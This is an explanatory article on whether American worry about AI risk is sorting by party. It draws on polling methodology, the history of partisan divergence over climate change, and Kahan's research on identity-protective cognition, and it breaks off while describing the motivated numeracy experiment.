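# Whether attitudes to AI risk are sorting by political and cultural identity

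## What sorting means and how a poll can show it

People disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. Some worry about their jobs or about chatbots in their children's lives, some about losing control of very capable systems, and some about none of these. American opinion on climate change follows party lines much more closely than it once did. Worry about AI could likewise come to depend on a person's party, religion, profession or attachment to technology. Political scientists call this kind of change sorting. It is easy to confuse with a general rise in worry or with people moving to extremes, and many polls can't be used to distinguish between them.

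### Disagreement, polarization and sorting

Disagreement means only that people hold different opinions. If half of a country fears AI and half does not, and both halves contain the same mix of Democrats and Republicans, the country disagrees but the disagreement is not partisan. Polarization means that opinions move further apart, so fewer people hold middle positions. Sorting means that people's attitudes on an issue increasingly match the group they belong to, whatever the average attitude is.

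In a hypothetical country of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, a pollster asks everyone in two different years how much they worry about harm from AI.

| | Democrats, year 1 | Republicans, year 1 | Democrats, year 2 | Republicans, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 40 | 40 | 65 | 45 |
| Somewhat worried | 40 | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| Not worried | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

This change could have happened without anyone becoming less worried, if 30 people moved from "not worried" to "somewhat" and another 30 moved from "somewhat" to "very". The share of the country that was very worried rose from 40% to 55%. But the change is also sorting, because party did not predict a person's answer in year 1 and partly did in year 2. It isn't polarization, because 80 of the 200 people were in the middle in both years. Now suppose the middle group of year 1 had instead split evenly in each party, leaving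 60 very worried and 40 not worried on each side. The middle would be empty, which is polarization in a pure form, but party would still not predict a person's answer.

The political scientist Morris Fiorina uses similar head-counts to argue that the American public has sorted over recent decades without polarizing. He gives abortion as an example in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*. For some forty years, Americans on average approved of legal abortion in about four of six listed circumstances. That average hardly moved, but Democrats and Republicans began to separate after 1992. Abramowitz (2013) disputed Fiorina's larger claim in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?*, replying that several scholars had found polarization in the wider electorate too, closely tied to polarization among politicians.

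Checking for polarization requires the middle answers, which headlines tend to leave out. In a British example that Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) give in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, 43% of adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. Without the 43%, the public would look pessimistic by two to one.

Sorting can happen when people change their opinions to fit their party, when they change party to fit their opinions, or when older people with mixed views die and younger people with more consistent views replace them. Fiorina thinks the evidence favours the first route over the second, though abortion may be an exception. The first route needs a signal, such as an elite cue, in which a politician, party, religious leader, executive or commentator shows followers what people like them think. Fiorina says officials and activists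 sort first, and the attentive public notices and follows. Delegates to the presidential nominating conventions had begun to diverge on abortion before 1973, and ordinary partisans took nearly two decades to catch up. Why people follow such cues is disputed. One theory is identity-protective cognition, in which people judge evidence in the way that keeps them in good standing with their group.

### What pollsters ask about

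"Worry about AI" covers several attitudes, and pollsters measure them with different questions:

- AI in daily life: do people feel more concerned or more excited about its growing use?
- Speed of development: is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace?
- Loss of control or extinction: how likely is AI to escape human control, or to kill everyone?
- Trust in companies: will they develop and use AI responsibly?
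- Trust in government: can it regulate AI effectively?
- Support for rules: has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount?

A partisan difference in one attitude to AI is weak evidence of a difference in others. A person can think AI is very dangerous but trust the federal government even less, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may still want strict rules for the company behind it. The parties also disagreed about regulating business long before AI came along, so a difference over AI rules may be part of that older disagreement.

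Some direct evidence suggests that attitudes to using AI and attitudes to governing it have different roots. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). They fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates which attitudes influence which others. People who expected AI to benefit them or society were more willing to see it used, but this expectation did not influence their views on governing it.

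The gap between parties can also vary by question within a single survey. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to have a bad effect on the country, but 22 points more likely to think the government had regulated it too little.

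### Computing the gap

The partisan gap is the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it, in percentage points. In the invented country, the gap in year 2 is 65 − 45, or +20. A negative gap means that a larger percentage of Republicans gave the answer.

The size of a partisan gap depends partly on who counts as a Democrat or a Republican. According to Pew Research Center's guide *Party affiliation*, pollsters usually ask people first whether they think of themselves as Republican, Democrat, independent or something else, then ask everyone outside the two main parties which one they lean towards. In Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026), 27% of adults in 2025 named each party at the first question. Another 20% leaned Democratic, 15% leaned Republican and 10% did neither. A gap therefore covers 54% of adults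 if it excludes leaners and 89% if it includes them. Pew counts leaners with their party because they mostly vote and think like its other supporters. But people who name a party straight away are older and more politically engaged on average, so excluding leaners will probably make a gap look wider, and mixing the two methods in one trend line would be a mistake.

The data scientist Downey points out in *Polarization and partisan sorting* that party groups also change membership between polls. Counting leaners, Gallup found Republicans 4 points ahead in the last quarter of 2024 and Democrats 8 points ahead a year later. Such shifts can create a gap in attitudes to AI. Suppose each party has 100 people, 50 of them worried about AI, and ten worried Republicans start leaning Democratic because they are annoyed with the president over an unrelated issue. Now 60 of 110 Democrats and 40 of 90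 Republicans are worried, a gap of +10 points, though nobody has changed their mind about AI. This counts as sorting under the definition above, but it isn't evidence that anyone followed a cue about AI.

Interviewing the same people twice helps show whether attitudes are sorting. Annenberg's researchers had already asked 1,241 of their respondents the core questions in February and March. They found that opposition to new local data centers rose by about 12 points in four months, whether they compared the two full samples or each person's two answers. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so opinion shifted a lot without widening the gap between the parties.

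To show a trend, the same pollster has to ask the same question more than once. Wording, answer options and the treatment of "not sure" all affect the percentages, and firms differ on each. Even one pollster's results may not be comparable over time if the wording changes. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) uses a dotted line to mark where the wording of its question on ChatGPT use changed. Repeated questions were scarce for a long time. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no survey that had tracked American attitudes to AI over the years.

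Polls that advocates pay for need extra care because the sponsor chooses the questions and can choose which answers to publish. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), from an advocacy group, includes a question on how far voters trust "the Trump Administration" to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Pew's question names "the U.S. government". The advocacy group's question is a fair one about the administration, but naming a president invites people to answer by party, so the difference between its partisan gap and Pew's should not be read as a trend.

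### Whom the pollster reached

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a probability panel, they draw home addresses or telephone numbers at random and invite the people they reach to take surveys regularly. For an opt-in sample, they take volunteers, mostly through online advertising and reward sites. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the AI surveys they could classify used probability samples.

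Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* tested three samples of each kind with the same survey in 2021 and checked the results against 28 benchmarks, mostly from official statistics. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from bogus respondents, who click through without trying to answer truthfully. About 8% of the opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions.

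Such people should shrink a partisan gap, since their answers have nothing to do with the party they claim. If they make up 8% of each party's respondents, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 18.4 points. Their number also changes from year to year, which is a bigger worry. AI has made the cheating easier. Pew Research Center estimated in May 2026 that someone running five bots could in theory earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, compared with $22 from Pew's own panel.

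The pollster Gary Langer goes further in *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), citing the American Association for Public Opinion Research's view that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is itself misleading, because the formula assumes random selection. By contrast, Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random recruitment no longer signals accuracy. They work for a firm that sells both kinds of survey, but they have a point. The cumulative response rate in Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) is 3%, so even a good panel consists of the few people who agreed to take part. In the 2021 comparison, all three probability panels overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points. Politically engaged people are the most sorted, so a panel with too many of them will tend to exaggerate the gap.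 Pew now weights its panel to match actual turnout, which should reduce the problem.

### How big a gap has to be

Suppose a pollster interviews 900 Democrats and 900 Republicans, and about half of each give the answer in question. At the usual 95% confidence level, the sampling error for one party is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 900) = 0.033, or ±3.3 points.

The gap between two groups combines two such errors. The errors are independent, so their squares add, and the gap's margin of error is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about ±4.6 points. A change in the gap between two separate polls combines the errors of both gaps, so its margin is √(4.6² + 4.6²), or about ±6.5 points. A measured rise from +4 to +9 is within that margin, so the true gap may not have changed.

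Those figures are too small because they leave out weighting. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily to make the sample resemble the population, which adds noise. The design effect measures this added noise, and Annenberg's was 1.67. Multiplying by its square root turns ±4.6 into about ±6.0, and ±6.5 into about ±8.4.

Margins of error vary widely between real polls. Pew's June 2026 survey, including leaners, had a margin after weighting of ±2.6 points for 1,826 Democrats and ±2.8 for 1,513 Republicans. The resulting margin is ±3.8 points on the gap between the parties and about ±5.4 on a change in that gap between two such surveys. The December 2025 poll from AP-NORC (2025), a partnership of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, had a more typical sample of 507 Democrats and 415 Republicans, again including leaners. Its margin is ±8.6 points on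 the gap, or about ±12 on a change between two polls like it, so a pair of such polls could easily miss a real ten-point widening. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* advises trusting a run of polls that move the same way more than any two of them.

Pollsters report gaps while psychologists usually report correlations, so it helps to convert. For two groups of equal size,

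r = gap / (2√(p(1 − p))),

where the gap is a decimal and p is the share of both groups together giving the answer. With 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans worried, p is 0.5 and r is 0.20. Squaring it gives 0.04: party accounts for 4% of the variation in who is worried, and the other 96% lies within the parties.

Whether 4% is small depends on the use. Rosenthal (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, showed that a correlation of 0.32, about 10% of the variation, is equivalent to 66% against 34%, which would be a large margin in an election. This conversion works best when the overall share is near 50%, and Thompson and Schumacker (1997) found that it badly distorts effects when the share is far from that. For example, 55% against 45% gives a correlation of 0.10, while 95% against 85%, also a ten-point gap, gives 0.17. Reports should always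 give the raw percentages alongside the correlation.

### Three tests

Evidence that opinion on AI risk is sorting by party should show the gap between the parties growing on a repeated question, by more than sampling error could explain and preferably over several polls. A wide gap in a single poll shows that the parties differ, but not whether they differed just as much five years earlier.

Sorting should also reach beliefs about the danger itself, beyond trust in whoever governs. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows why. In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to have low confidence that the government can regulate AI, counting leaners with each party. By 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely to. In between, the White House had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The gap could reverse again after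 the next election without anyone changing their view of what AI might do. Questions about loss of control, extinction or harm to society are much better evidence of sorting, though some respondents may be thinking of the president even when they answer those.

Finally, the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely. Elite cues reach them first, and sorting rises with political involvement, which Fiorina lists among the findings that researchers can accept with some confidence. If Democrats worried more only because they hold different jobs or live in different places, the gap should be roughly as wide among people who never watch the news. This test is the hardest to run because it needs a very large survey or several pooled ones. Splitting 900 respondents per party into thirds by political attention leaves 300 in each, so the gap in any third has an error of ±8 points.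 The difference between the gaps in the most and least attentive thirds has an error of about ±11 points before weighting.

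## How concern about climate change became partisan in the United States

Climate change is the standard American example of an issue that sorted by party, and polling on it began before that happened. It first drew wide attention in the summer of 1988, when the country's worst drought in fifty years coincided with congressional hearings on climate change (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser 2000, *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*). Since 1989, Gallup has asked Americans how much they "personally worry" about a list of environmental problems. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber 2013) compares the answers from 1990, 2000 and 2010, counting people who only lean toward a party as independents. In 1990, Democrats, Republicans and independents worried about global warming almost equally.

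Guber then combined each person's worry about six problems, including global warming, into a score from 0 to 18. With age, education, income, race and gender held constant, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010. Half of the 1990 respondents scored 15 or more, which left the parties little room to differ, but the difference had doubled by 2000 even though average worry was slightly higher.

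### The Gallup series

The clearest long series comes from another Gallup question, about when the effects of global warming will begin. The table gives the percentage who said the effects had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and those for March 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026). The party figures seem to exclude independents who lean towards a party, because the 2016 paper compares self-identified Democrats and Republicans, and Gallup lists independents separately.

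| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52 | 48 | +4 | 48 |
| 2001 | 61 | 49 | +12 | 54 |
| 2004 | 57 | 42 | +15 | 51 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | +34 | 61 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | +41 | 50 |
| 2016 | 75 | 41 | +34 | 59 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | +54 | 61 |

The national figure hardly changed between 1997 and 2010, while the gap between the parties grew from 4 points to 41. The national figure was the same in 2026 as in 2008, although the gap had grown by another 20 points. Each poll reached only about 1,000 adults, including roughly 300 from each party, so a change in the gap has a margin of error of about ±11 points. The dip between 2010 and 2016 could therefore be noise, but the rise from 4 to 34 points is too large to be explained that way.

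Which party moved more depends on the period and the question. Democrats account for 24 of the 30 points by which this gap widened up to 2008, and Republicans for 14 of the 20 points since. But when Gallup asked whether the news exaggerates global warming, Republicans moved more in the early period. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who thought so rose from 37% to 59%, while the share of Democrats fell from 27% to 17%. A theory that explains only why Republicans became sceptical therefore leaves much of the divergence unexplained.

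Democrats and Republicans are now very far apart on climate change on almost any wording of the question. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans blamed rising temperatures mainly on human activity, compared with 72% and 52% in 2001. Only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about warming, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded. The Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) shows a narrower gap on the more basic question of whether there is solid evidence that the planet is warming. In that survey, which lists unaffiliated people separately, 94% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans said there was. On policy, Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a March 2026 Pew survey in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans,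 counting leaners, wanted more federal action. That gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question.

### Kyoto and the organised opposition

Environmental laws used to attract votes from both parties. Guber (2017) notes in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that no senator voted against the 1970 clean air amendments, and the 1990 amendments passed the House by 401 to 25. Jim Inhofe, who cosponsored the 1990 amendments, carried a snowball onto the Senate floor in 2015 to cast doubt on global warming. Even in the 1970s, Democrats in Congress voted for environmental protection more often than Republicans, but ordinary voters showed little sign of a similar divide.

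The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set mandatory limits on greenhouse gas emissions, is the earliest plausible cause of the split among voters. President Bill Clinton's administration began campaigning for it on October 6 with a televised White House conference. Clinton and Vice President Al Gore argued for action, while many prominent Republicans expressed doubts. Krosnick and colleagues counted 12 television stories on global warming from July to September and 224 from October to December. Newspaper stories rose from 214 to 519.

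The same three researchers had commissioned national telephone surveys just before and just after the campaign, with 688 and 725 respondents, and published the results in the magazine Resources as *American Opinion on Global Warming*. The share of all adults who thought the world had been warming barely changed, from 77% to 79%. Among strong Democrats it rose from 72% to 86%, and among strong Republicans from 68% to 69%, so the gap grew from 4 points to 17. Strong partisans made up only part of each sample, and if there were 120 per party, the margin of error on that 13-point increase would be more than ±15 points. The gap also widened on three other questions, by between 7 and 13 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the same people answered all four. The effect on the wider parties was limited at first, and in 2001 Gallup found a gap of only 12 points between all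 Democrats and all Republicans.

McCright and Dunlap, in *Defeating Kyoto*, describe how conservative think tanks mobilised between 1990 and 1997 to persuade Americans that global warming was not a problem. They call the conservative movement's opposition a major reason why the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Dunlap and colleagues describe a wider network of opponents that included fossil fuel companies, the US Chamber of Commerce, conservative media and a small number of dissenting scientists.

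Mainstream news carried the think tanks' doubts less often than one might expect. Krosnick and colleagues found that in the last three months of 1997, only 15% of newspaper stories and 8% of television stories contained even one expression of doubt that global warming exists. Conservatives could hear such doubts elsewhere, and Gallup has pointed to the radio host Rush Limbaugh and other commentators who attacked the evidence from the 1990s onwards. The think tanks may also have influenced voters mostly through politicians. In 2002, the consultant Frank Luntz advised Republican candidates on how to oppose climate measures without putting voters off. If the think tanks persuaded Republican leaders, who then persuaded Republican voters, industry-funded doubt worked through party cues, and studies that treat the two as competing explanations will understate the effect of the doubt.

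### Gore, carbon pricing and the activists

Gore, the Democratic presidential candidate in 2000, returned to the subject in 2006 with the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. The Breakthrough Institute's *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) argues that the film widened the divide between the parties. The institute, a think tank that campaigns for technological solutions to climate change, cites Gallup polls in which the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried about climate change "a great deal" or "a fair amount" grew from 24 to 35 points between 2006 and 2008. It also quotes the Yale researcher Anthony Leiserowitz, who found that the film put off at least as many people as it engaged because many already disliked Gore. The sociologists Robert Brulle and Aaron McCright replied that no reputable researcher would blame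 Gore for the partisanship.

The polls suggest the film mattered less than the institute says. In Gallup's polls, the partisan gap in the share of people who worried "a great deal" was 32 points in March 2006, before the film came out, and 29 points in 2008. The gap on whether the news exaggerates global warming was already 38 points in 2004. Much of the sorting had therefore happened before the film came out, though Gore may still have contributed to it, since he was one of the main messengers on climate change in 1997.

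The next big fight came after Barack Obama's election in 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and tried to pass a law capping emissions and letting companies trade the right to emit. Groups in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, campaigned against it in the spring and summer of 2009 with help from Americans for Prosperity, an organisation that Dunlap and colleagues link to the industrialists Charles and David Koch. The timing makes it harder to argue that this campaign turned Republican voters against climate science. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell from 42% in March 2008 to 32% in March 2009, before most of the protests, and then only to 29% a year later. The share of Democrats who thought so fell too, by 8 points in the first of those years, which suggests that the recession, or something else affecting everyone, caused part of the decline.

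The activists probably did more to keep the parties apart than to separate them in the first place. In *Democrats and Republicans increasingly divided over global warming* (2011), a Michigan State University news release, McCright said denial had become "something of a litmus test for Republican candidates". Guber notes in the 2017 review that when Mitt Romney accepted the basic science while seeking the Republican nomination, he was warned that this was "untenable for a Republican". Committed partisans were further apart than the parties as a whole. In Gallup's 2016 poll, 89% of liberal Democrats and 30% of conservative Republicans thought warming had begun, a gap of 59 points, compared with 34 between all Democrats and all Republicans. This doesn't settle whether primary voters pushed candidates to the right or candidates taught primary voters what a conservative is supposed to think. Dunlap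 and colleagues describe scholars as still divided on that point.

### Why the attentive divide most

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, is an influential account of how leaders' disagreements reach the public. In Zaller's model, people must receive a message before they can accept or reject it, and those who follow politics receive many more messages. People tend to reject messages that clash with their existing loyalties, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. They then answer poll questions using whichever accepted messages come to mind.

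An invented example shows why the model predicts the widest gap among attentive people. Democratic leaders put out ten messages that warming is dangerous, and Republican leaders put out ten that the danger is exaggerated. Attentive voters hear eight of each and accept seven from their own side and one from the other. Inattentive voters hear two of each and accept both from their own side, plus one from the other side because they don't realise where it came from. Suppose everyone answers a pollster from one accepted message picked at random. Seven eighths of attentive Democrats and one eighth of attentive Republicans will call warming dangerous, a gap of 75 points. Among inattentive voters the shares are two thirds and one third, a gap of 33 points. If the leaders of both parties said warming was dangerous, paying attention would raise concern in both parties and no gap would open.

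Later polls fit the prediction well. In Gallup's polls from 2001 to 2008, Democrats without a college degree were 15 points more likely than Republicans without one to think warming had begun, according to Dunlap and colleagues. Among graduates the gap was 30 points. From 2009 to 2016 the two gaps were 29 and 45 points. In the later period, the partisan gap was also wider among people who said they understood global warming very well, at 51 points, compared with 28 among those who did not say so. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, found the same pattern in ten Gallup polls: concern rose with education and self-reported understanding among Democrats, but rose less or even fell among Republicans. Education and self-reported understanding are only stand-ins for attention to politics.

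The surveys around Kyoto show the opposite pattern. The gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans grew from 1 point to 20 among people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming, but only from 9 points to 11 among those who said they knew more. Krosnick and colleagues explain that uninformed people hold weaker opinions and so are more willing to take their party leaders' word. Zaller's model can also accommodate this result, because a sudden burst of coverage can reach people who normally miss political news, while attentive people may have already taken sides. On that reading, informed people show the widest gap over the long run, but less informed people can shift more during a heavily covered campaign. A researcher looking for early sorting should check both groups.

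Identity-protective cognition, which Dan Kahan set out to test in his climate experiments, predicts the same pattern as the model but explains it differently. On this account, knowledgeable people divide because they are better at defending their group's position, not simply because they hear more from their leaders.

### Attempts to separate the causes

Three research teams have tried to work out which of these influences mattered most, each with a different method.

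Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined many polls into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010 and tested which factors rose and fell with it. Elite cues and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Extreme weather had no effect, and the publication of scientific information had very little. News coverage affected concern, but the coverage mostly followed politicians' actions and the state of the economy. The model explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet (2012).

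Carmichael and Brulle later extended the index to the end of 2013, using 74 surveys and a structural equation model, which let them estimate indirect effects such as politicians influencing the news and the news influencing the public. They measured one kind of cue by scoring climate statements as for or against climate science or action. Elite cues and the economy again affected concern, as did campaigning by advocacy groups. Scientific information had no effect. Weather did, unlike in the earlier study, so the finding on weather is fragile. They acknowledge that, with only 52 quarters of data, they cannot draw firm conclusions about cause and the full model probably fits the data too closely. A larger problem for the question of sorting is that both studies explain average concern, which can stay level while the parties move apart.

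*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) addresses the question more directly because it looks at Republicans separately. Merkley and Stecula measured climate scepticism using nearly 200 polls, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986, and used software to identify party cues in news stories. Changes in scepticism were associated with cues from party leaders, including among Republicans, and Democratic cues mattered most. They conclude that Republicans were reacting against Democrats more than following their own leaders. They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

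The backlash account fits the prominence of Clinton and Gore in 1997. But Democrats tend to be in the news about climate change when they are proposing a policy, and a Republican who dislikes the policy might become more sceptical whoever proposes it. The news data therefore cannot easily separate dislike of the messenger from dislike of the policy. An experiment can, because the researcher chooses who delivers the message, but it measures an immediate reaction, whereas sorting on climate took decades.

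Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared American conservatives' doubts about climate science with their doubts about evolution. Conservatives are more sceptical than liberals of both. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it did not predict their doubts about evolution, which party politicians rarely argue over in the news. A general distrust of scientists doesn't explain this difference, because it would lead conservatives who follow the news closely to hold similar views on both subjects.

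Tesler supports this with evidence from other times and places. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The United States was the only country compared where political interest predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals. Answers in a national survey experiment suggested that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing consensus in Congress on evolution would have little effect.

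Tesler provides the best evidence that leaders' cues drove much of the sorting, because several different comparisons agree. But conservatives choose how much news they follow and where they get it, so those who followed it most closely may already have been the most hostile to regulation. Cues also can't be the whole explanation. A 2015 Pew survey, which Guber cites in the 2017 review, found that in Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, too, people on the left were more likely than those on the right to see climate change as a major threat. Changes in party membership probably also widened the gap, since many conservative white Southerners left the Democrats over these decades.

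Part of the partisan gap on global warming would probably have opened without Kyoto or Gore, because partisanship was growing generally. Guber's 2013 comparison found the parties also moving apart on air pollution, contaminated soil and rainforests. But global warming had the widest gap of any problem in Gallup's 2010 poll, so the general trend does not explain the whole gap.

### Conditions for sorting

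By the autumn of 1997, four things were in place that seem to have helped sort climate opinion by party. One country's history can't show which of them were necessary, especially since they arrived at nearly the same time, but earlier episodes give some hints.

- A policy whose costs fall mainly on one party's coalition. Limits on greenhouse gases threatened fossil fuel companies and offended opponents of regulation, both of which had more influence among Republicans. Cost alone was not enough, since the clean air law of 1990 also imposed costs on industry and most Republicans in Congress voted for it.
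- A messenger from one party. Clinton and Gore led the campaign for Kyoto, which gave Democrats a reason to agree and Republicans a reason to object. In 1990, a Republican president signed the clean air law.
- Organised opposition. Think tanks, companies and commentators supplied Republican politicians with arguments against the science as well as against the treaty, so that a dispute over policy became a dispute over facts.
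- Repeated news coverage. Officials in George H. W. Bush's administration opposed a climate treaty as early as 1989 and set off a debate in the media about whether warming was real. Coverage then faded, and Gallup's gap was still only 4 points in 1997. It took the Kyoto campaign and another decade of recurring argument for most voters to learn which side their party was on.

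## Identity-protective cognition and its critics

Zaller's model and the theory of identity-protective cognition predict different effects from showing everyone the same facts. If attentive people divide only because they hear more from their own leaders, doing so should bring them closer together. If they judge facts to suit their group, it could leave them as far apart as before, or further apart.

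### Why being wrong can pay

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the theory of identity-protective cognition with several psychologists. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that people depend on groups for company, trust and sometimes a living, and that a position on a factual question, such as whether humans are heating the planet, occasionally becomes a sign of belonging to one of these groups. Getting such a fact wrong does a person no harm, since one voter or shopper can't change the climate or the law, but disagreeing with friends about it may end the friendships. Everyone therefore has a strong private reason to read the evidence as their group does, and hardly any to read it accurately. Kahan and colleagues think people respond to this pressure without necessarily noticing it.

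People can work out what their friends believe without scientific training. But those with training can use it to find support for the group's position that others would miss, so on this theory skill widens the division. A country that can't agree on the facts makes worse policy, which hurts everyone, but nobody can fix that by changing their own mind.

The main rival explanation, which Kahan and colleagues call the science comprehension thesis, is that people disagree about risks because they understand too little science and go by gut feeling. If that were right, the best-informed members of opposing groups would mostly agree.

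The social penalty for dissent explains what people say better than what they believe. Friends can only punish dissent they hear, so someone could repeat the group's view in company and privately believe the scientists. Only experiments can show whether the pressure to conform changes how people read evidence.

### Measuring cultural worldviews

To test the theory, a researcher has to know which group a person wants to stay in good standing with. Researchers can use political party for this, but Kahan has more often used cultural worldviews, an idea he took from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), they argued that disputes about danger are part of a longer dispute about the ideal society. Douglas had already sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Grid" is how far rank, sex, age or family decides what a person may do,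 and "group" is how far people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves.

Douglas and Wildavsky's main example was the environment. People who want more equality and solidarity already dislike commerce and industry, so they readily believe that factories are dangerous. Individualists value commerce and expect such claims to lead to restrictions on it. People who favour hierarchy hear a warning about pollution as a criticism of those in charge.

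In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan describes problems with early attempts to measure these outlooks. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, gave each worldview its own scale, so one person could score high on both hierarchy and equality. Kahan's team instead used two continuous scales, one running from equality to hierarchy and the other from communal duty to individualism, so that each person has one position on each. One statement on the hierarchy scale is "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." Someone who scores high on both scales is a hierarchical individualist, and someone who scores low on both is an egalitarian communitarian.

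Other cultural theorists objected that these scales leave out fatalism, which Douglas had counted as a way of life. They also argued that outlooks belong to institutions, so people change outlooks as they move between home, work and church. Kahan answers that nobody has run the experiment that would show this. Douglas herself complained that the scales had an "American feel". Kahan accepts that they would probably work badly in Sweden or Brazil, and says researchers should write new questions for each country.

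The wording of the individualism scale raises a further problem, because it includes the statement "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money." Someone who agrees with that will probably also oppose regulating AI, but this wouldn't be evidence of group loyalty. Worldview scores are more informative when they predict a belief about facts, such as how dangerous something is.

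### The white male effect

American surveys have long found that white men worry less about many risks than women and minorities do. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, suspected that worldviews explained this. In 2004 they surveyed 1,844 adults by telephone, including an extra sample of 242 African Americans, and combined answers about nuclear power, global warming and pollution into one score, with higher scores meaning more concern. Scores within a group typically differed from the group's average by about 0.6.

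| | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.34 |

Among egalitarian communitarians, race and sex made little difference to concern. Hierarchical individualist white men were much less worried than anyone else, and they made up 49% of the white men in the survey. Race stopped predicting concern once the regression included worldviews, and sex stopped predicting it in a regression that singled out hierarchical white men. Kahan and colleagues reason that these men have the most to lose, because their standing comes from running the industries and institutions under attack.

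The top and bottom halves of the table differ in reliability. Only 8% of the 153 black men, about a dozen people, were hierarchical individualists. Worldviews also improved the prediction of concern only moderately, raising the share of variation explained from 21% to 27%. The 2005 draft attributed the pattern to "status anxiety", while the version published in 2007 as *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* attributed it to identity-protective cognition. The survey results fit either explanation, because a survey can't reveal a motive.

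### Does knowledge widen the division?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested the two theories against each other on climate change, with 1,540 Americans. In *What is the “science of science communication”?* (2015), Kahan reports that people who scored highest on science and reasoning were no more concerned than those who scored lowest, and that people with opposing worldviews were furthest apart among the highest scorers. If ignorance were the problem, higher scorers should have been more worried, and the worldview groups should have moved closer together as scores rose.

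The wide division among people who score well on science tests is good evidence that better science teaching would not end the argument. It is weaker evidence for identity-protective cognition, because these people probably also follow the news more closely, and Zaller's model predicts a wide division among them for that reason alone.

The motivated numeracy experiment avoids the problem by giving everyone the same new evidence. In spring 2013, Kahan and colleagues measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and willingness to reason with numbers, and then showed each of them a small table of results. Some people saw a trial of a skin cream. An invented table shows the trick:

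| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 100 |
| Did not use it | 80 | 20 |

Most people see in the top row that 200 is more than 100 and decide that the cream works. Others decide the same by comparing 200 with 80. But only 67% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 80% of those who didn't. Other participants saw the same numbers relabelled as counts of cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns, with crime falling or rising. The experimenters also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, which reversed the correct answer.

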